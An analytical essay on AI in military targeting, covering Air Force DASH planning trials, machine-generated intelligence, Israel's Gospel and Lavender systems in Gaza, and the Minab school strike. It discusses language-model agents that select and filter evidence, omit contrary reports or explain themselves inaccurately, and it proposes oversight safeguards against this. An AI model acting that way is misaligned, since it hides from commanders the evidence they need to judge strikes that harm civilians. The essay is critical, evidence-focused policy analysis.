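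In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which gives military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots for general office work. A few months earlier, a senior Pentagon official had said that fewer than 50,000 of the department's three million people used AI in their jobs, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A general chatbot is not a targeting system, but what people type into it determines whether they are using it as one. If an officer pastes in only the engineers' report and asks for a summary, the chatbot gives a faithful account of Monday's inspection, but the summary lacks whatever the officer chose not to paste.

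### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the U.S. Air Force began comparing plans made with AI against plans made by people, in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The organisers discussed the particular risks of language models but did not specify in their accounts which tools contained one, so the results are evidence about AI planning software in general. The Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times faster in the first experiment, with no more mistakes than people made.

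For DASH-2 in summer 2025, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build software that matched weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, making them about 400 times as fast per plan.

The difference is much smaller if someone has to check the plans. Suppose each check takes two minutes. The ten machine plans then take just over 20 minutes to produce and check, or about two minutes each, while the three human plans take 22 minutes, or a little over seven minutes each. The machine's speed advantage per plan falls from 400-fold to less than fourfold, which is still useful, and the commander has more plans to choose from.

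Some of the tools produced far more options than anyone could check. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander might look at only five, and the program that picks those five would then have more influence on the outcome than the one that generated all 300.

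The official article on DASH-2 described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance", but Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of the AI's plans were viable. Both statements could be true if the human plans had similar faults. The article also says that one tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%. The general's example of an error was a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud. A specialist would probably notice this error, but an officer who had read dozens of options that morning might miss it.

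At DASH-3 in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom worked with seven development teams on harder problems, such as protecting a disabled ship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%.

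The Air Force scored the plans itself, and in its accounts it does not say how many plans there were or whether the scorers knew which ones came from software. A score of 48% could mean 12 sound plans out of 25 or 480 out of 1,000, and the first would be much weaker evidence. The comparison also sets the best of seven tools against typical human performance. Comparing it with the best human team would be fairer, and the other tools' scores would show how much a buyer could expect from a tool chosen in advance.

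The task was unusually hard for the human operators. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind DASH, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the organisers deliberately took operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most knew air operations but also had to plan for space, cyber and naval problems. One had only two years of training and no experience with electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unfamiliar, unclassified substitutes for their usual systems and data.

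People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of weapon performance. The people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the 97% tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written instructions into a form its software could use. This preparation is fair if staff would have time to do it before a real operation. But in a war, the spreadsheets may change an hour before the decision, and the result doesn't show how well the tool would work with material that hadn't been prepared.

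Claude's example from DASH-2 involved weather, which played only a limited part in DASH-3. The simulation could not fully include it, so people introduced events such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% score is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed the earlier problem.

Ohlund also said his team observed no hallucinations, or made-up output. This is encouraging, but hallucination is only one of the four errors in the bridge example. A plan that doesn't account for the resident's call can still send trucks onto a broken bridge, even if it contains no hallucination. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Using it as a starting point seems realistic, provided the officer can identify the missing 20%.

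According to Ohlund, none of the DASH-3 tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in his team's model for producing an executable plan. A later experiment had a more useful design because it tested whether people do better with the tools, which is what a commander needs to know. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that compared crews' performance with and without the companies' tools, in scenarios where even the rules for using force could change midway. Her account gives no speed or viability figures.

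### Intelligence products with "no human hands"

A summary can also draw on reports that no person wrote. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyses satellite images and maps for the American government. In June 2025 its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said it was already circulating intelligence that "no human hands" had touched. According to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, each of these products has a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence.

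The label shows whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the product, or did both. This matters because when software only distributes an analyst's work, a person has already judged what is in the image, but when software also does the analysis, the commander may be the first person to judge it.

Whitworth later announced that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence with the help of language models. He left the agency in November 2025, and it is unclear whether the agency met his deadline. His successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, told Congress in April 2026 that analysts use computer vision to sort, analyse and distribute intelligence faster. She did not mention products made entirely by machine (Bredenkamp, 2026), but she testified two months before the deadline, so this does not show that the agency dropped the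 plan. She expects the agency's data intake to more than triple by the 2032 fiscal year, which adds to the pressure behind the plan.

Whitworth thought that a person might need to double-check the output for targeting, warnings of attack and safe navigation. The label helps with this as long as the reader sees the original product. If the satellite report on the bridge carries the label and a language model condenses all three reports into "The bridge is passable", the label is lost unless a developer has made the assistant copy it into the summary.

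### Who interprets the evidence

Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, the chief planner of coalition air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that what matters most is whether AI supports or controls the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it. His distinction works well when software supplies a fact that a person can weigh, but it is harder to apply when software has selected which facts the person gets.

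Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that agents built on language models shift the important judgements to earlier stages, before a person approves a strike. She focuses on data fusion, which combines data from many sensors. Older fusion programs follow rules that people set in advance, such as sending an alert whenever a vehicle crosses a line. An agent can take a goal in ordinary language, break it into smaller goals, choose which sensors to use and change its plan as reports arrive. It can also decide when to ask a person for help.

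In one of her examples, a drone image shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request suggests a different number of trucks. An agent might conclude that the mismatch matters and search for hidden vehicles. This is useful, and older software could hardly do it. But the agent is interpreting the evidence, and an officer who sees only its conclusion may never learn that the sources disagreed.

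The agent's memory can make its behaviour harder to predict. If its memory includes a case where a shadow changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, the agent may later accept a weaker match under trees. An officer might see it treat two seemingly identical cases differently and not be able to tell easily whether a relevant memory or a mistake caused the difference.

The minimum standard Davidovic proposes for human involvement is that a person's judgement must form a real part of the explanation for the outcome. The reason a strike hit one building and spared another will often lie in how the evidence was selected and interpreted. If an AI agent did that work, she argues, a person's approval explains very little about why the strike hit that building.

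Davidovic answers the objection that a person still makes the final decision by comparing the approver to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone who looked like the accused was seen nearby and that the accused owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that supports an alibi. The prosecutor files the charge, but the missing video is the main explanation for the wrongful charge. She replies to the objection that people could supervise the agent in real time by saying that it does too much too quickly for a supervisor to follow without another AI.

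One reply is that human staffs also leave out or misread evidence. In the targeting process that Defense One outlines, based on Joshi's account, an intelligence directorate compiles thousands of possible targets, a weapons specialist matches munitions to them, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and a planning staff turns the result into a war plan. The commander who approves that plan has seen a tiny part of the evidence. In the Kabul strike, people misinterpreted eight hours of video without using AI. In Davidovic's analogy, too, a human police officer leaves out the alibi.

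Filtering alone therefore cannot be the objection to agents. A better reason to treat them differently from analysts is that they may not explain their omissions accurately. If the commander asks why the resident's call was left out, an analyst may remember the decision and explain it. A language model generates new text, which may sound reasonable without describing what actually produced the summary. Agents' mistakes may also be more alike, since ten headquarters with the same model and search settings might all overlook the same call, while ten analysts probably would not.

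One advantage of software over a tired intelligence officer is that a tester can run the same model on 1,000 old cases, add or remove one report, and see whether the answer changes.

Davidovic's argument is strongest for agents that also decide what to collect. Suppose an agent judges the bridge question settled and sends the only available drone to look at another road. There will then be no fourth report on the bridge, and even an officer who reads every file will not find the broken support. The argument is weaker for an assistant that only searches existing reports, because an officer can still read the evidence. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with agents for data fusion, and she found no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice, her main illustration, is built around a language model. The Pentagon nevertheless intends to use agents, and its AI strategy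 of January 2026 calls for them "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Wood and Rebera (2026) are more optimistic about the user. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, they argue that people can responsibly use software whose workings nobody fully understands if they have good judgement, suitable training and enough knowledge of what it does. In one of their examples, a system flags an unarmed person as a threat, but a human reviewer watches the footage, sees no weapon and takes the matter no further. The reviewer can catch the error because the footage is available. Training and good judgement are useful, but an officer who reads only "The bridge is passable" has no evidence to apply them to.

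### Safeguards for summaries

Different safeguards would expose different parts of the bridge problem.

| Safeguard | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | The engineers' report dates from Monday | The resident's call, which the summary does not cite |
| A dissenting summary | The call, and the gap in the satellite image | Any report that the search did not find |
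| Sampling checks | How often summaries leave out such reports | The mistake in this particular summary |
| Stated confidence | The answer is uncertain | The reason, unless the assistant gives it |

Summaries should include source links, which are easy to add and help readers catch many invented claims. The links work best when the source's date appears beside the claim, because a busy officer will not open every link. A separate list of reports that the search found but the summary did not use would help readers spot some omissions.

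A second model can write a dissenting summary, using the same reports to argue as strongly as it can that the bridge is unsafe. It would probably start with the resident's call. But if every answer comes with an objection, even a weak one, readers will learn to skip the objections. A headquarters could request dissenting summaries only for decisions that are dangerous or hard to reverse. Using a different model for the dissent would also help, since two copies of the same model may overlook the same thing.

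In a sampling check, a reviewer picks summaries at random, reads all the underlying reports and counts the serious errors. The reviewer also has to search the files independently, or the check will miss whatever the assistant's search missed. The sample needs to be fairly large, because even if a reviewer finds no serious omission in 50 summaries, the true rate could still be almost 6%. At that rate, a headquarters that produces 1,000 summaries a day might have nearly 60 with serious omissions.

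The assistant can state confidence in two ways. It can pass on the ratings that people gave the reports, so that the officer sees "high, but from Monday" and "low, from last night". Or it can give its own number, such as 90%. Like a detector's score, that number means little until someone has checked such numbers against real outcomes. An untested 90% could make things worse, because the officer could mistake a guess for a measurement.

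Davidovic rejects a ban on these agents as unrealistic, and her alternatives include safeguards that do not depend on a language model's interpretation. A few lines of ordinary code could compare the dates of the reports on the bridge and display any that is newer than the one the summary cites, whatever its confidence rating. The officer would then see the resident's call and could send someone to look at the supports before the first truck arrives. This would still depend on the search finding the call, so the files would also need to record the bridge's location in a standard form. The code could then find every report from within, say, 500 metres, including one about "the crossing by the mill".

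## Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers have told journalists how often their targeting software was wrong in Gaza and how long they spent checking its output. The Pentagon has not disclosed either of these things about Maven. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies much of what the officers said. The war began after Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023 that killed around 1,200 people. By mid-December, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023).

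Two systems have received most of the attention. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, reportedly recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender reportedly scores people by how likely they are to be militants.

### Buildings and people

Gospel searches intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks, and returns the coordinates of suspected tunnels, rockets and other targets. In a Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, Dwoskin (2024) describes Gospel as a layer on top of hundreds of predictive algorithms. One of the military's image-recognition algorithms searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. An analyst can check a result like this by looking for the fabric in the photograph. A former officer said such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes.

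Gospel also recommends the homes of suspected militants as targets, according to *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 article by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. A photograph is much less help here, since a home is listed only because of what someone believes about a person who lives there.

Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that analysts had at times produced only 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. On 2 November 2023 the IDF announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. At the 2021 rate, Gospel would have produced about 2,700 in the 27 days since the Hamas attack. Either it had become much faster, or most of the 12,000 came from lists that people had built before the war. The second explanation fits The Washington Post's report that the military started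 with an existing target bank and turned to Gospel when the bank ran low.

Officers told +972 Magazine (*‘Lavender’*, 2024) that Lavender gives almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a rating from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise a person's rating, as can changing phones or addresses often. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a 2023 lecture by an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, and believes that the tool he described is either Lavender or a closely related one. That tool uses positive-unlabelled learning. People give it examples of known militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, since nobody has confirmed who among them is a civilian. The tool works out what the known militants have in common and scores other people by how closely they match.

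If a detector labels a truck as a tank, anyone with the image can check the label. Lavender's score rates whether a person belongs to an organisation, which an image can't show, so an analyst has to find separate evidence, such as an informant's report. The patterns behind the score also have innocent explanations, since people in a war change addresses when their homes are bombed and change phones when they lose them.

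The training examples can be wrong too. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If so, even a program with perfect mathematics would have learned to flag people who communicate like rescue workers.

### What the officers said

The investigation relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with these systems. Some of its best-known claims are better supported than others.

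| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants | Four officers |
| In a hand-checked sample, 90% of the marked people were linked to Hamas | Officers, number not given |
| A reviewer spent about 20 seconds on each target | One senior officer, "B.", about his own work |
| A strike on a junior militant could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians | Two officers, one for each figure |

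About two weeks into the war, staff checked the sample of several hundred people. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. B. said that because the armed groups have no women in their ranks, he mainly checked that the target was a man, often by listening to the target's voice. A strike still depended on a separate estimate of civilian harm.

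Another program, called Where's Daddy?, tracked phones and alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. B. said a common mistake came from a target handing his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, and listening for a male voice would not catch this.

Because the officers are unnamed, outsiders cannot easily check their accounts. But some of them defended the practice, which makes the accounts hard to dismiss as complaints from opponents. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The officers disagree about timing. One, "E.", said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, so it would have been ending just as the army approved the wider use of Lavender. Another said that a few weeks later the tracking programs included everyone Lavender had marked. It is therefore unclear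 how many strikes followed the 20-second procedure.

### What a 10% error rate would mean

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10% of them, it wrongly marked 3,700. The 10% rate came from a sample of several hundred people. If the sample had 300, the true number of errors could easily be anywhere from about 2,500 to 5,000. These figures are not estimates of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and many strikes killed people who were not on it.

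A list this accurate requires a very low false-positive rate, as does a detector of rare military vehicles. Lavender would have correctly marked 33,300 militants and wrongly marked only about one in 600 of the remaining residents. If it had wrongly marked one in 100, the list would have included more than 22,000 people who were not militants.

The 90% accuracy figure may not apply to the full list of 37,000 names. B. said that 37,000 was the peak, and that the number changed with the score the army required. If 90% of those names were correct, the list included 33,300 actual members of armed groups. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group that Lavender also covered, could account for the other 3,300, but then the program would have had to find nearly every member of both groups. It seems more likely that staff measured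 the 90% on a shorter list, or counted more people as Hamas.

The meaning of the 10% figure depends on what the checkers counted as a correct result. +972 Magazine describes the sample in one place as a test of "affiliation with Hamas" and in another treats the 10% as people outside its military wing. A police officer who works for the Hamas government is affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter. If the checkers counted him as a correct result, the share of marked people whom the army could not lawfully attack was higher than 10%. The sample also would not include mistakes that arose later, when the tracking program followed a phone that had passed to someone else.

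A program can improve if its users report its mistakes, but a reviewer who checks only that the target is male will find few to report. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from RUSI, a London defence research institute, found no indication that the military corrected the model while using it.

### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF (2024) says that Gospel and Lavender help analysts find and compare existing intelligence. In its account, which it updated in October 2026, Gospel suggests objects that may have a military connection. An analyst independently examines the basis for each suggestion and decides whether the object is a military objective, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the decision. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of that strike's military advantage and expected harm to civilians. Neither tool may be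 the sole basis for choosing a target.

The IDF describes Lavender as a database that organises several sources of intelligence about members of armed groups, and says it is not a list of people eligible for attack. It also told the Guardian in April 2024 that it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

This denial is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 lecture, in which the head of the unit's data science and AI centre described a system that learns from known militants and finds other people who resemble them. He said his team ranked the results and chose the threshold, although people made the final decisions. The denial to the Guardian covers any such system, so the difficulty remains even if the scoring program is a separate tool and only the database is called Lavender, as may be the case.

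The IDF's and the officers' accounts of how much checking took place differ partly because the IDF is describing its directives, while the officers are describing what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that the accounts largely agree on what the tools do. The IDF's published replies do not include a count of the targets that reviewers rejected, which would help show how well the checking worked in practice.

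### Seconds, minutes or hours

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and found a much wider range of review times, with analysts taking from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender. Before the war, analysts had to support a Lavender prediction with two pieces of intelligence from human sources. The military cut this to one at the start of the war. In some cases, poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming Lavender's prediction at all. One person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male.

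Kahn and colleagues conclude that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". They argue that the level of confidence commanders accepted, in other words Israel's rules of engagement, was what mattered. They make this point in a footnote and cite only Dwoskin's article. The article supports their doubt that every target got 20 seconds, but it also reports that some targets got no real check. The person who described the male-only check independently supports part of B.'s story. The evidence fits a process that varied a lot between units and weeks better than it fits either a standard 20-second review or careful vetting throughout.

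A staff shortage does not fully explain the shortest checks. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the military's target centre. If 100 were on duty at any time, they could have spent three minutes on each of 37,000 people in less than a day. Spending five hours on each would have taken 77 days. They also had to vet Gospel's recommendations, but they could have made longer checks if commanders had been willing to strike fewer targets. Even in three minutes, a soldier can only read the evidence already in a file, and can rarely find out whether a man has left Hamas or given away his phone.

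The commanders who approved targets may also have known less than the IDF's description implies. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but former senior officials said the intelligence reports senior commanders received did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. An internal audit had found that some of the Arabic-language software misunderstood important slang. Hamas members used the word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish this from references to the fruit. A commander who did not know that software had interpreted a call would have had no particular reason to ask for the recording.

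AP (2025) found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the week leading up to the Hamas attack. This figure doesn't measure how many targets the models helped to choose, since it could include translation and office work. The increase still suggests that a review of Gospel and Lavender alone would miss some of the software that handled the evidence.

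### The rules set before the check

Commanders and officers decided how many names reached the reviewers. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the score needed to mark someone as a target, under pressure from superiors who shouted for more. In an invented example, a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, of whom 1,000 are not militants. A lower threshold adds 5,000 people with weaker evidence against them, of whom 2,000 are not militants. The list grows by a quarter, but the number of people wrongly marked triples. The error rate for the whole list rises only from 5% to 12%, although it is 40% among the added names.

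The permitted number of civilian deaths can matter more than the error rate. If 100 homes each held one marked man and ten other people, all civilians, a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike would allow the army to bomb every home. If ten of the marked men were not militants, a perfect identity check would stop ten strikes and save 110 people, but the other 90 strikes would still kill 900 civilians. A limit of five would rule out every strike. B. said the army lowered the limit from 15 to five after the first week, which made attacks very difficult when whole families were at home, and later raised it again. The IDF denies setting such limits by category and says it assesses each strike individually.

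Any limit on civilian casualties also depends on a count of the people inside the building. One soldier told The Washington Post that his unit used a simple formula for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Software estimated how many people were in a district from the phones connecting to a nearby tower, then divided by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25% or less, the building got a green light and went to a commander for a decision. For example, 200 phones in a district of 1,000 residents would give an estimate of 20%, but if the phones' owners had 300 children and relatives with them who had no working phones, the true figure would be 50%. Before the war, according to Human Rights Watch, Gaza had about 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions, fewer than one for every two residents, and Israel then cut off the electricity people needed to charge their phones. Even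 if the district figure were correct, the unit could not tell from it whether 40 people were sheltering in one building.

Software can find more buildings of a particular kind, but people also chose which kinds to look for. In the first five days, about half of the 2,687 targets were what the military calls "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the military hit them to put pressure on Hamas through the civilian population, while the military said that each contained a legitimate military target.

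Kahn and colleagues are therefore right to focus on what commanders accepted. Much of the human control over these strikes lay in setting thresholds and limits on civilian harm and in choosing targets, and a longer final check would not have changed those decisions. Some of them were made lower in the chain of command. One officer said that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

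A person who sets a threshold decides about thousands of people while knowing nothing about most of them. The IDF's procedures require individual examination of each target and each strike, which no threshold can provide. Someone still has to look at the particular man and house, with evidence other than the score, and have the authority to call off the attack.

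## The strike on the school in Minab

The United States struck an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Officials said that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders had all reviewed the target. The reviewers believed it was a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from Iran's regular army, because the target database still listed it as one.

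### A school on a former base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had belonged to an IRGC naval compound. Commercial satellite images show that the walls and entrances separating it from the base were complete by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation. The New York Times (2026) noted in March that the school's exact opening date is unclear.

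The New Indian Express' *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* carries a reconstruction of the strike by the Associated Press (AP). More than 30 Iranian schools share the school's name and serve families with close ties to the IRGC or other state institutions. The Minab pupils, all of them civilians, included children of officers at the base next door and children from the town, where most people belong to the Baluch minority.

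In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noted in a digital tool that the site had changed. The tool wasn't linked to the database from which planners draw targets, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

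Accounts differ on what the analyst wrote. The Decoder's headline describes a note saying that the site was a school, but the article mentions only changes to the site. Senator Kaine's office (2026) published a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that refers to an analyst's concerns about whether the classification was accurate. A note about new walls would be much easier to dismiss than one that said "school", since a military base might also have new walls.

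The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering data by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees both MIDB and its intended automated replacement, MARS, which is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Outdated data was already a problem in the mid-2010s, when some American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

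### The days before the war

Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack. Staff then had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to a New Indian Express article on Bloomberg's findings. The school was entered into Maven under its old military classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

Two people briefed on the early findings told CNN that U.S. Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, created the coordinates from outdated DIA information (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, carried by KSL). Staff also reportedly used satellite images that were seven years old and did not show the school. This is puzzling, because images that old would date from about 2019, after the football pitch had appeared in commercial photographs. The images may have been older or less sharp than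 reported, or people may have looked at the school without recognising it.

Three sources told CNN that before the strike, senior officers received messages saying that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). Two of them said commanders bypassed the warnings because they did not want to delay the target lists significantly. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. These accounts do not establish that anyone warned commanders about a school.

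### The morning of 28 February

It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. News that bombs were falling on Tehran at around 9:40 reached the school while hundreds of pupils were probably inside. Teachers rang parents and asked them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing.

One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who told him that their own father was on the way. He was at a supermarket ten minutes later when he heard the explosions, and he went back. He found two burned bodies in the rubble that he thought were those of his relatives, but he could not be sure.

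AP analyzed satellite images and found damage to at least five buildings in the compound. Bloomberg counts two Tomahawk cruise missiles, while Just Security describes three strikes. AP could not establish how many munitions hit the school itself.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. The investigative group Bellingcat worked out the location of a video that shows a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring naval facility on the same day. Munitions experts found that missile fragments in photographs were consistent with Tomahawk parts, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use that missile. But President Trump has said "I don't think it was us", and in July he told Fox News that nobody might ever be able to say what happened.

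### How many people died

Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. Minab's prosecutor announced on 9 April that the strike had killed 156 people, 120 of them pupils. A United Nations fact-finding mission repeated his figures in September, according to *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. The toll of 182 comes from adding 168 children and 14 adults, figures that CNN attributed to Iranian state media in a report carried by KEYT. But AP gives 168 as state media's total for all the victims. If AP is right, 182 probably counts the adults twice.

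Other figures fall in between. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives at least 165 dead, and Human Rights Watch (2026) cites Iranian authorities for at least 175. Bloomberg reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. On the first evening, doctors estimated that the local hospital had at least 108 bodies and warned that this was likely an undercount.

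The prosecutor's figure seems the most reliable. He announced it almost six weeks after the strike, when there had been time to identify more of the dead. It is also lower than the 168 that Iran's government had used in its publicity, for example on the national football team's jackets, so a wish to inflate the toll does not explain it. Outsiders still can't confirm the figure, because most foreign journalists could not enter Iran and four months later AP knew of no public list of all the names. Human Rights Watch did match some names on unofficial lists to the labels on body bags and coffins.

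### How firm the account is

| Part of the account | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The site looked like a school by 2018 | Commercial satellite images |
| American missiles hit the compound | Video, fragments and officials' accounts |
| The 2019 note never reached the target database | Officials' accounts |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Three unnamed sources |
| Some staff expected Maven to find errors in the data | Officials' accounts |
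| Maven's ranking affected how many people died | Inference |

Anyone with the satellite images can check the first claim, but what officials say about the inquiry can't be verified outside the government because the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, so it is unlikely that one person invented the story. The main points have also stayed the same since March, when a US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

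The sources may still have reasons to stress particular causes. An officer who approved the target might prefer to blame the software, and an official who opposed Hegseth's staff cuts might emphasise the cuts. Their accounts are therefore better evidence that a failure occurred than of how much it contributed to the strike.

### Why the mistake survived

Of the problems proposed to explain the strike, old data is the only one that, if fixed, would have kept the school off the target list. The children would still have been in some danger, because planners would probably still have attacked the base next door. But the planners would have known about the school and could have chosen a smaller weapon, a different aiming point or an hour when the classrooms were empty.

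Time pressure explains much less about why the record was wrong, because the site had been misclassified for years before the rush. The rush may explain why nobody rechecked the record in February, but this was a planned attack on a fixed site, and the United States chose when the war began. Laurie Blank, who served as a special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office from 2022 to 2024, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack without time to plan.

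Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had been neglected as a career and had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. The long history of missed corrections is more consistent with a shortage of specialists than with a few rushed days.

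Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm mitigation staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site. The rules did not require a review, but officials told Bloomberg that one could have reduced the risk.

If staff had three 12-hour days to check 1,000 targets, a single specialist would have had only about two minutes for each, while a team of ten would have had more than 20. In 20 minutes, a person can search for the site's name and look at several years of photographs. The cuts therefore probably removed a real chance to find the school, although the database was already wrong long before them.

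Some Centcom staff also expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms. If staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data was sound, they made an error of omission, a form of automation bias.

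Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. Its description of its responsibilities agrees with what the people familiar with its contracts said. No public evidence shows that the software caused the strike, but the best evidence would be in the unreleased inquiry. Software can work as its contract requires while its users rely on it for something it doesn't do, and both the supplier and the military have an interest in finding that out before a war.

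This explanation has to fit with CNN's report that alerts about old intelligence existed. Perhaps only senior officers saw the alerts, and junior staff assumed the data had passed a check. The alerts may also have come from a different program, since the reports do not establish that the "target-development platform" was Maven. Or staff may have known that the software warned about old data and therefore expected it to compare sources for contradictions, which is a much more complex function.

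### Whether an AI chose the school

No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school by itself. The wrong classification came from people and a neglected database, and people approved the strike.

Headlines have gone further, both in blaming AI and in clearing it. NDTV's headline blames an AI "kill chain", although the article lists old data, haste and staff cuts as well as reliance on AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than a human team. That may be true of software told to look for schools, but the military had AI in its targeting process, and the process still didn't catch the error.

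Artificial Bureaucracy's essay *Kill Chain* recounts that much of the early coverage asked whether Claude, the language model in Maven, had selected the school. Lawfare argues that the use of AI is the wrong focus and that the problem lies in the Defense Department's choices. This is fair with regard to blame for the classification, but the software may still have made a difference.

Software can add to the harm without introducing new errors. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement. In a hypothetical database where one record in 200 is badly out of date, a list of 100 targets has about a 39% chance of containing at least one such record, and a list of 1,000 will contain about five. The error rate is the same in both cases,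 but faster software lets the military act on more records in the same week.

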